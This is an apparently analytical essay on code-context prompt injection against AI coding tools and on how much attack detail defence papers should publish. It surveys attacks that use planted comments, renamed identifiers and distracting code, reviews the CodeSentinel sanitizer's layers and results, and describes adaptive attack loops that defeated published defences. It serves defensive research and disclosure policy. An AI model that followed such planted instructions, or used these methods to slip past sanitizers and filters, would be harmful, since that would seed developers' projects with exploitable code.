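# How much attack detail to publish with a defence against code injection in AI coding tools

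## Code-injection attacks on AI coding tools and the terms of the disclosure debate

AI coding tools use large language models, called code LLMs, to write, complete, repair or review software. Much of the text these models process comes from strangers, including open-source code and its comments, documentation, and bug reports. Anyone who can write such text can hide an instruction in it. If a code LLM acts on the instruction, the attacker has influenced a project without having access to it. This attack is called code-context injection, and the exact text or code that makes it work is its payload.

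Researchers who publish a defence against these attacks need to tell readers something about the attacks so that they can judge the defence, but attackers can read the same papers. People in software security have argued about a similar problem for more than thirty years, and most of the terms used in this debate come from that argument.

### How a stranger's text reaches the model

A coding tool sends its model much more than the developer's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this input is put together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a tool that can run commands and edit files as well as make suggestions). Codex starts with standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may call. It then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions the user has configured, a note on the working directory and, last, the developer's request. The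 model returns either an answer or a tool call, such as opening a file. Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the input and queries the model again, so anything a stranger wrote in an opened file becomes part of the input. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the developer gets a reply.

Each item in the input carries a role label that indicates how much weight its content should have relative to other items. VS Code, a widely used code editor, also keeps the developer's words and the tools' output in separate messages, but according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* (2025), these are then "blended into a single text prompt" on the server. The labels become markers in the same stream of text as the content they label.

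Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much those markers matter inside a model. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave a model a conversation in which every passage was labelled as user text. For passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning, style outweighed the label, and the probes assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and 2% to user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

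Better training can probably help a lot, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that it cannot guarantee protection. The argument concerns how reliably anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a text alone, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. TV is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap, so the error vanishes only when there is no overlap. The representations plainly overlap at the model's input, where the word "should" becomes the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in, where context has altered the vectors, the paper assumes an overlap without proving it, and this is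 the step most open to challenge. The theorem also rules out only a perfect model, so a model that failed once in a million attempts would be consistent with it. It does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides which actions go ahead.

### From a planted comment to a security hole

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides the model's input into a region the developer wrote and an untrusted region that holds everything else, including imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and the output of other tools. This division is enough to trace an attack from start to finish.

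Suppose someone posts a useful code sample on a public forum. The code is sound, but a comment in it recommends an insecure way of handling the data that visitors type into a website. Months later, a developer pastes the sample into a project and asks the assistant for the next function. The assistant combines the request and the open file into one input, with no enforced boundary between the developer's text and the untrusted text, and the model writes the function the way the comment suggests. The function works, so it passes the developer's tests, but it contains a weakness that the comment's author knows how to exploit.

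A scanner checking the forum sample for vulnerable code would have found none, because the developer's own assistant wrote the vulnerable code afterwards. This distinguishes the attack from the older hazard of copying bad code off the internet. The attack worked on all ten open-weight models that Munir and colleagues tested, which produced weak code in 77 to 92% of completions when the input contained such a comment.

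An attack on a coding agent can make it take an action instead of writing a flawed function, and there is some evidence of such attacks from outside the laboratory. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that is hidden from people but visible to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the project maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which shows that those attackers had studied the project first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any.

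These low numbers are evidence against treating every public bug report as malicious. But the search looked only for hidden text, so it would have missed an instruction in plain view, like the comment in the forum sample.

### Related attacks

The name "injection" comes from an older family of attacks, the best known of which is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. An attacker types database commands into the name field of a web form, for example, a poorly written program pastes them into its query, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers not to expect an equivalent for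 language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, without the distinction between instructions and data that is built into a database.

Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which data that an attacker has written into memory runs as code. Memory holds both data and code, much as a prompt holds both data and instructions, and containing the problem took roughly three decades of measures in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection and separates them from prompt injection, because the machine can enforce the difference between data and code. The disagreement matters less because all of them recommend controls outside the model.

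An attacker can also produce the same insecure function by poisoning the training data so that certain contexts later trigger bad completions. This requires a way into the training pipeline, and it changes the model's parameters. Code-context injection does not change the parameters and affects completions only while the planted text stays in the input, although the insecure code it produced may stay in the project for years.

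In code-context injection the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user wants something the model was trained to refuse. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction within prompt injection, the wider class of attacks that insert instructions into a model's input. The attacker is the user in direct prompt injection and whoever supplied the outside content in indirect prompt injection, which includes code-context injection. Munir and colleagues point out that refusal training offers little help against code-context injection, because a slightly insecure function looks like ordinary code and gives the model nothing obvious to refuse.

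### Kinds of defence

Sanitizers remove or neutralize suspicious parts of the context before the model reads them. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with comments, text strings and names in code. Training can teach a model to give the developer's instructions priority over any in retrieved text. Restrictions on what an agent may do limit the damage from a successful attack. GitHub describes asking the developer to confirm sensitive actions and running the agent's commands in a sandbox, away from the developer's own machine. Output screening checks the code a model has written for weaknesses. By default, GitHub's cloud agent does this and also checks for leaked passwords and malicious dependencies.

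Blocklists of known attack phrases are the crudest sanitizers, and David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can always rephrase. They also raise false alarms. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. Automatic filtering left 123 candidates, but 116 of these were harmless, many of them from security discussions.

### Why a paper on a defence is dual-use

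Dual-use work helps attackers as well as defenders. A paper on a defence has to state which attacks the defence stops, so that readers know what it is good for, and explain how it works, so that others can check it and build on it. An attacker who reads the paper learns which attacks work against tools that lack the defence, often with their success rates. The attacker also learns what the defence looks for, and therefore what to avoid. Cheng and colleagues, for example, explain what each layer of their sanitizer detects but keep their attack descriptions to "high-level categories".

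Disclosing a working attack endangers everyone without protection, which is nearly everyone on the day a paper comes out, while describing the detector endangers only the people who rely on it. How much they lose depends on the kind of defence. A filter that looks for particular patterns can lose a good part of its value once attackers know the patterns, but a sandbox with no access to the developer's passwords holds up just as well when the attacker has read its documentation.

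The risk from working attacks is the one software security has the most experience with.

### How software security came to its disclosure rules

A finder who discovers a flaw in someone else's product has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including the proof of concept (working code or input that demonstrates the flaw), with little or no warning to the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and they publish together on an agreed date. The embargo is the period before that date, when those who know the details keep them private. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* adds the term limited disclosure, which matters for papers on defences. In limited disclosure, the public learns of the flaw but not the proof of concept or other technical details. According to CERT/CC, even coordinated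 cases typically result in limited disclosure on the agreed date.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of flaws since 1988. According to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, people had traded flaws in secret until then, and the Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 because CERT was not doing the job very well. In 1994, a Bugtraq contributor argued for publishing everything because other people could then check whether the same hole existed elsewhere, third parties could write better patches, and vendors would move faster. The contributor compared this to cryptography, where no one trusts an algorithm that outsiders have not examined.

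Whether vendors really did move faster was disputed from the start. A correspondent at Purdue University had seen no evidence of it, and their contacts at computer companies reported only that publicity sometimes pushed them into releasing fixes with less testing. In *full disclosure*, der Mouse (1994) replied that asking company staff gets you the companies' side. The exchange rested on impressions, and positions that later became customary had little measurement behind them.

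By 1999, advocates of disclosure were also arguing, in the magazine of the computing association USENIX, that if one person has found a flaw, someone else probably has too, or soon will, so secrecy mostly keeps the victims uninformed. Vendors disagreed. SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure* quotes Microsoft's Scott Culp as saying that administrators can protect their systems without knowing how a flaw works.

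The lasting compromise was to keep flaws secret only until a deadline. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced to Bugtraq's readers that CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC could shorten or lengthen the period in response to active attacks or unusually serious threats. It defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that they came out anyway, often with working exploits and before vendors had a fair chance to respond. The deadline gave vendors both time to fix a flaw and a reason to do so. The negotiations also helped the people who found flaws. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, count negotiating full-disclosure practices among the ways the hackers of the 1990s turned themselves into employable security experts.

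CERT/CC now considers coordinated disclosure the best balance. It avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" as too vague, since a finder can notify a vendor and still leave users without a fix. Coordinated disclosure has spread to volunteer projects. Under OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, maintainers draw up an embargo list in advance.

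All of this assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw before the embargo ends, which is less certain in machine learning. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a weakness common to every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, and asks who should have been told about it. The inventors of gradient descent could not have fixed anyone's product. Code-context injection raises some of the same difficulty. A vendor can close particular routes, as the VS Code team did with several, but if David C and Pant and colleagues are right, no patch will remove the underlying confusion, so researchers who waited for one would never publish.

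### Kerckhoffs's principle

One answer to the danger that a paper will reveal what a defence looks for comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put the assumption more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace how security researchers extended the idea from ciphers to systems in general. They grant that hiding a design can slow attackers, who must first work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on it, because a hidden design gives a false sense of safety and gets no outside scrutiny.

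A cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's standard because all its secrecy sits in the key, which users can change. A sanitizer has no close equivalent to a key. Its exact settings may be private, but an attacker with a copy of the tool can keep trying inputs until one gets through. The principle is therefore harder to satisfy for sanitizers than for ciphers, and it is easier to assume a knowledgeable attacker than to test against one. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distils known attacks into security rules for a coding agent's standing instructions. The paper allows that an attacker may know the method and have read published examples of the rules, but the jailbreaks in its experiments were fixed rewordings that nobody had tuned against the rules in use.

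Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about how to design a defence. An author can follow it fully, publishing every detail of how a sanitizer works, without publishing any payload that would succeed against someone else's unprotected tool. Hall and colleagues do not ask for more than that. Security by transparency, as they describe it, leaves room to decide what to disclose, to whom, and what to keep secret.

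## What the CodeSentinel paper disclosed and what it left out

Cheng and colleagues promise in the ethics statement of their June 2026 paper on CodeSentinel to describe attacks only in "high-level categories". Most of the paper does this, but one appendix gives much more detail. What that appendix reveals depends on how the defence works and how well it did in tests.

### The three layers

CodeSentinel cleans the untrusted context before the model reads it, for example by replacing a misleading variable name with a neutral one. It first uses a parser called Tree-sitter to turn the code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are the elements of the code. It then examines four kinds of node that an attacker can often change without changing what the program does: comments, text strings, names, and decoy blocks, which are pieces of code that attract a model's attention but rarely or never run.

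The layers run in order from least to most computation, and once one layer catches a node, the node skips the rest. The first layer applies fixed rules. One rule detects phrases that try to override the model's instructions or imitate another role in the conversation. Another detects invisible characters and unusual amounts of symbols or punctuation. A third rates possible decoys by multiplying salience by (1 − reachability), so a prominent block that the program cannot reach scores high.

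The second layer looks for statistically odd text. Because outsiders cannot see inside a commercial model, CodeSentinel uses a small local model, the surrogate, as a stand-in. The surrogate gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the layer records the negative logarithm of that probability, which is large for unexpected tokens. A few strange tokens would barely change the average for a whole file, so the layer works node by node. It takes three measures for each node: the average over the most unexpected tokens, the value for the most unexpected short stretch, and the largest sudden jump. It then compares each measure with clean nodes of the same type, using z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the node's value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the clean nodes. Without this step, a normal comment could look odd because comments are less predictable than variable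 names.

Some planted text uses no known phrase and reads naturally. The third layer tries to catch it by its effect. It neutralizes one node, runs the surrogate again and measures how far the output has moved:

s(n) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₋ₙ ‖ M), where M = ½(P + P₋ₙ)

Here P is the surrogate's probability distribution over its possible outputs with node n in place, P₋ₙ is the distribution after n is neutralized, and M is the average of the two. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The whole expression is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if neutralizing n doesn't change the distribution and 1 if the two distributions have no possible outputs in common.

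If the surrogate reviewing a function gives the answer "safe" a probability of 90% with a certain comment in place and 20% without it, the score is about 0.40. If removing the comment lowers the probability only from 90% to 88%, the score is below 0.001.

A high score means that a node affects the output, but harmless nodes can affect it too. For example, a comment warning that a list may be empty should change the code a model writes next. The third layer could therefore remove some of the most useful comments in a file. It can also miss text that affects the commercial model but not the surrogate.

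### Results on six published attacks

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on six attacks from earlier papers. Two of these add text that the program ignores. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) introduced INSEC, which inserts a short comment into the code that a model is completing. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack, since renamed ShadowCode, that spreads such text through packages and other code that developers import.

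Two more attacks work by changing names in code. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes changing names in shared code so that it runs as before but leads an assistant to write flawed code. ITGen, the method in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025), also replaces names and learns from its failed attempts.

The last two attacks target models that review code. *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Flashboom, which draws the reviewing model's attention away from a real weakness. *CoTDeceptor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, presents a system that keeps disguising malicious code until a model that reasons step by step fails to flag it.

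The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious nodes that the tool flagged). A tool needs both to be high to score well. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80, compared with 0.70 for CodeGarrison, 0.51 for DePA and 0.30 for KillBadCode. CodeGarrison was the strongest rival on every attack. The last column below gives CodeSentinel's score on each attack when Cheng and colleagues set its detection thresholds without using that attack.

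| Attack | Method | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | CodeSentinel, attack held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | Added comment | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ShadowCode | Added text | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| XOXO | Renaming | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Flashboom | Distraction | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ITGen | Renaming | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CoTDeceptor | Disguise | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

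The comparison somewhat favours CodeSentinel. All three rivals look for poisoned code, such as code planted in training data, and Cheng and colleagues mark none of them as a defence against indirect prompt injection in their own table of related work. The same table lists several defences built for that purpose, but the headline comparison includes none of them. CodeSentinel may therefore lead mainly because it was designed for this task and the three rivals were not.

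The held-out test is encouraging, with the average falling only from 0.80 to 0.76. The largest losses are on the two renaming attacks, where the planted text looks most like ordinary code. But the attacks were held out only from threshold selection. CodeSentinel's designers already knew that attackers use comments, names and decoys when they chose which nodes to examine, so an attack of a kind that nobody had yet published would be a harder test.

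Cheng and colleagues also tested whether attacks on three commercial models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, still worked after sanitizing. The success rates fell by 19.39, 12.51 and 15.86 percentage points. For the second model, the rate fell from 18.32% to 5.81%, a little under a third of the original. That starting rate was low compared with those in the attack papers. Štorek and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to write working but vulnerable code in 50% of their tests, though they searched for a separate set of new names each time and needed more than 4,000 queries on average.

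### What sanitizing costs clean code

An F1 score is a poor measure of how much a defence damages clean code, because it combines false alarms with misses and depends on how many malicious nodes the test set contains. Every false alarm removes a comment or a meaningful name that the model could have used. Cheng and colleagues recognize this by including a penalty for damaging useful code in their formal statement of the problem.

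Real attacks are rare, so false alarms matter more than the test scores suggest, and a tool for everyday use needs a very low false alarm rate. At the rate of hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, a sanitizer that wrongly flagged one item in a thousand would damage roughly 3,300 clean items for every attack it caught. This is only a rough guide, because developers also meet other kinds of attack.

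The defence also adds delay, mostly from the surrogate's scoring and the third layer's repeated runs, so the fast rules run first.

### Results when the attacker knows the defence

The six attacks were static, meaning their inventors designed them before CodeSentinel existed. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues add three adaptive attacks by an attacker who knows CodeSentinel's architecture and algorithms. Each targets a different weak point in the third layer. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.74 under the first, 0.62 under the second and 0.66 under the third.

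It is unclear what these numbers measure, because they are labelled AUROC in the table's caption but F1 in the text. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious node above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is probably the right label, because CodeSentinel's AUROC in the main test was 0.82, the same as the starting value here, while its F1 was 0.80.

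CodeSentinel's drop from 0.82 to 0.62 looks worse if the scores are AUROC than if they are F1. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, so the most damaging attack would have cut CodeSentinel's advantage over guessing from 0.32 to 0.12, a loss of more than 60%. F1 has no fixed score for guessing, and a fall to 0.62 on that scale sounds moderate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that CodeSentinel "does not collapse", which is easier to accept if the numbers are F1. They deserve credit for running adaptive tests, although three attacks are a small sample of what a determined attacker might try.

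In a separate test, attacks tuned against DePA lowered its F1 from 0.50 to 0.23 and CodeSentinel's from 0.81 to 0.72. Tuning an attack against one defence can therefore make it somewhat more effective against another.

### What the paper tells an attacker

The category names reveal the least. Cheng and colleagues sort eleven attacks from related work into categories such as metadata injection and semantic transformation. An attacker who learns that renaming variables can mislead a model still has to find names that work.

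For someone who wants to attack an unprotected coding tool, the reference list is more useful than anything Cheng and colleagues wrote themselves, because it leads to papers with working attacks. Those papers were already public, and a defence paper can hardly avoid citing the attacks its defence was tested on.

Disclosing the detection algorithm endangers only people who rely on CodeSentinel or on something modelled on it, but the description is detailed enough for an attacker to build a copy and practise on it. Publishing the algorithm follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and the paper would have little scientific value without it.

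The appendix on adaptive attacks discloses the most detail. For each of the three attacks, Cheng and colleagues explain which assumption it exploits, what the attacker does and how far the score drops, so a reader can see which works best. They also state the quantity used in one attack and the type of optimization used in another. A competent programmer could rebuild all three from the description, although it includes no payloads.

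The three-sentence ethics statement is accurate about the six borrowed attacks but not about the appendix. A high-level description would give only an attack's category and effect, and the appendix also gives the steps. Another figure goes slightly beyond categories by showing how a misleading name in a C program led a model to a wrong answer about a memory error, but that example is probably harmless.

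Readers need some account of the adaptive attacks to judge whether they were serious attempts, so none of this is a reason to leave out the appendix. The ethics statement would have been true with one more sentence saying that the appendix describes ways around CodeSentinel and why it does so.

### What the attack papers released

At least four of the six attacks (INSEC, XOXO, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor) came with public code. Their papers differ considerably in what else they disclose.

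Jenko and colleagues were the most careful about what they printed. They told the developers of the affected models 45 days before making any version of the study public, and they left the optimized attack strings out of the paper and supplement, using dummy strings as illustrations. They also released their dataset and attack code so that other researchers could replicate and extend the work. They reported that finding a string for one type of weakness cost at most $5.80 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and took about six hours on commercial graphics processors for the open-weight models. Anyone who could run the code could therefore generate replacements for the missing strings with about the same money or computing time.

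Štorek and colleagues reported their attack on GitHub Copilot to GitHub before publication. They then published the full example of the attack and released their code. By that time, their tests indicated that this specific example no longer worked. The general weakness remained, however, and the method still succeeded more than 87% of the time after they trained models on examples of the attack. They acknowledge that others could misuse the work but argue that nobody can design a defence without knowing how the attack works.

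The Flashboom release was the most complete, and included the source code, the dataset and the attack results. Li and colleagues had reported the problem to the vendors, who acknowledged it and were still working on fixes when the paper came out.

CoTDeceptor provides some evidence that attack code can help defenders. Li and colleagues trained a small detection model on disguised malicious code generated with CoTDeceptor, which a defender could not have done with a high-level description of the attack. The model's recall rose from 44% to 78%, while its precision fell from 67% to 58%. Its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.67, above that of two larger models from the same family that lacked the training.

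Yang and colleagues published the most attack detail. The 2024 version of their paper contains a complete payload that made GitHub Copilot suggest a destructive command, along with the command itself. Cheng and colleagues disclosed less about ShadowCode, but this keeps very little from an attacker who follows the citation to Yang's paper.

### What outsiders can check and use

Cheng and colleagues announce no release of code or data, and web searches have found no public repository for CodeSentinel. However, anyone can download at least four of the attacks.

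Outsiders can still check a fair amount of the CodeSentinel paper. Its tables are detailed enough for a reader to spot the confusion between AUROC and F1. It also describes the defence's layers fully enough for a skilled team to build its own version and test it with the public attack code. If that version scored about as well, the result would support the general idea behind the defence.

Without the original samples, nobody can rerun the CodeSentinel paper's tests to confirm its numbers, or see which nodes counted as malicious. The labelling matters most for the renaming attacks, where the malicious element is an ordinary-looking name and two careful people might label the nodes differently. Readers also can't check whether the rival defences ran with sensible settings. Providers change and withdraw the commercial models, so the drop from 18.32% to 5.81% may soon be impossible to reproduce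 even with the code.

Releasing the sanitizer and the labelled samples would fix much of this, but it would also give attackers a copy of the sanitizer to test their attacks against, and the samples would contain payloads. Cheng and colleagues could have released the detector alone, or the clean samples and the scores for each node. Either would have let outsiders check more of the work without giving them a collection of attacks.

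Developers can imitate the paper's design. *CodeSentinel and the Code-Context Injection Surface* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, adapts it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Codex CLI cannot run CodeSentinel directly because the second and third layers need a surrogate model. The post therefore proposes a script that scans files before the agent opens them, a separate service that parses code and flags odd nodes, and a second model that reviews the agent's planned actions. It acknowledges that this review is not equivalent to measuring a node's influence.

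The script is also much weaker than the layer it replaces. It rejects any file that contains one of a few set phrases or a certain kind of hidden character. The post recommends it against INSEC and ShadowCode, but Jenko and colleagues report that most of their attack strings are hard for people to interpret and mix words, code and unusual symbols, so a short list of English phrases would probably miss them. Like other blocklists, the script would also reject harmless files about security. The post gives no test results for any of its three substitutes, and CodeSentinel's scores do not apply to them.

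Even the original would leave much of an agent's work uncovered. Cheng and colleagues say it sanitizes one piece of context at a time and does not fully handle reasoning across a whole repository or long interactive sessions, both of which are normal for an agent like Codex. The post therefore also relies on Codex's sandbox, and it ranks cutting off the agent's network access above any of the scanning.

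## Testing a defence hard enough to support its claims

Most papers on defences rely on a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks, as CodeSentinel's headline scores do. Such a list is easy to run, and different teams can use the same one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a large example for coding assistants, AIShellJack, which has 314 payloads covering 70 techniques. A static set is good for showing that a tool is vulnerable, but it gives much weaker evidence that a tool is safe, because real attackers who fail can try something else.

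### Why static attack sets overstate protection

A list of known attacks can become outdated, because newer models may resist attacks that worked on older ones, even without a defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran the standard attack from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks for AI agents, against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The attack never succeeded, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score with GPT-5 Mini on this static test. The researchers' own search for attacks then succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

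A defence can also fit the list too closely. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports on prompt-shield, a free set of injection detectors. One detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set generated for the project, but scored zero on 50 documents that had played no part in its design, 30 of which contained hidden instructions.

### How an adaptive test works

Researchers learned from image classifiers that a convincing evaluation had to include attacks built to beat the particular defence. These classifiers mislabel a picture after tiny, deliberate changes to it. As Nasr and colleagues recount, variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in one paper.

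For images, a short program could usually find such attacks. Text is harder to search because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to find a string of 20 tokens, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. Many researchers went back to fixed lists of attacks, or ran ready-made attack programs with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

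In an adaptive test, the attacker proposes several attacks, scores how close each comes to succeeding against the defended system, and uses the best to propose new ones, repeating this until an attack works or the budget runs out. The scores matter because an attacker who learns only whether an attack succeeded can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. People can run this loop by hand, a language model can rewrite earlier attempts, or reinforcement learning can train a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.

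### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues applied these methods to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
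| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% against MELON, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task against Data Sentinel |

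Filters are the defences most similar to code sanitizers, since both have to recognize an attack from its text. The attacker in these tests could see each filter's confidence score, which is realistic if the attacker can run a copy of the filter.

The MELON result gives a rough idea of how much a published description helps attackers. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full access to the paper and the code.

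Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Nobody told the participants which defences were in place, and they still beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. People did better partly because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded on 75%.

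Most individual submissions failed. Only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. A paper could report that rate as near-perfect protection, even though someone eventually broke the defence.

The study does not show that every defence fails. None of the 12 defences was built specifically for code. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Progent, which enforces rules on an agent from outside the model, also has encouraging results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's developers tested it with their own adaptive attacks, which succeeded only about 0.5 to 4.2% of the time.

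### The April 2026 test of output filtering

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) also found that checks outside the model did best. They put three secrets, including an access code, into a chatbot's standing instructions, and an automated attacker tried to extract them with ten attacks per round. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks: no defence, six single defences, all six together, and all except output filtering.

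Short tests were misleading because the attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time and then succeeded suddenly. Prompt Sandwiching, which here put the security rules at both ends of the instructions, leaked only a scrap of text in the first 25 rounds but nearly everything in round 277. The input sanitizer, which combined fixed patterns with a language model, broke in round 39.

Every configuration leaked except the two with output filtering. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

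The result of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched replies for exact text from the instructions. A reply that passed the filter therefore contained almost nothing the scorer could count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that reworded or encoded secrets would get past both. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its products.

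"Only output filtering held" also understates how well the other defences worked. With the filter removed, the remaining five together let something leak in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the scorer never detected a secret.

The filter's success probably won't carry over to code. It compares each reply with a short list of known strings, but insecure code can take too many forms to list. When Munir and colleagues screened the vulnerable code their attacks had produced, the best screen missed about a third of it, even though the attacks hadn't been tuned to evade it.

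### Newer tests, including tests on code

There is less evidence from coding tools, but it supports the same conclusion. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and concludes that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. Most of the 18 defences it examines stopped less than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. The 85% figure is only a rough guide because it pools results across many different targets and measures of success.

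In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that a fixed comment changed 3 to 17% of the verdicts of four AI systems that check code for flaws, while adaptive comments changed 91 to 100%. Their best defence, a sanitizer, let through fewer than 3% of the adaptive comments, but the attacker had tuned those comments before the sanitizer was in place, so this was a static test of the sanitizer.

In Munirathinam's tests, another of the prompt-shield detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks until the attacker took its design into account, and then it caught none. The full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks in a separate test, but those attacks targeted only one detector in the set, and nobody had yet tried to beat them all together.

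*AgentBouncer* (2026) is a good model for testing a defence on code. The defence controls the requests that a coding agent's programs make to the operating system. Its developers paired each attack goal with a real repair task from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of GitHub issues, and used a separate attack route for each capability they assumed an attacker might have. This lets readers see which results matter for their own tools. The attacks ran in isolated containers against decoy files, so the tests endangered nobody.

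Among general tests, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used one of the strongest automated attackers so far. In this Google DeepMind study, 16 AI agents shared notes while searching for attacks in 100 scenarios, with at most 320 attempts per scenario. The goal was always a harmless but irrelevant action, so a model could not pass just by recognizing danger. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full 320. The researchers switched off the defences outside the model, so deployed products may do better.

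When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario over the first 150 attempts. A perfect score can therefore mean that the attacker was too weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier methods for training attackers with reinforcement learning also fail against frontier models, because the attacker never finds a success to learn from.

### From one try to many

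A success rate usually describes one try, but attackers can keep trying. After CodeSentinel had cleaned the input, attacks on one commercial model succeeded 5.81% of the time. If each try is independent and has this chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0581)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.9419¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

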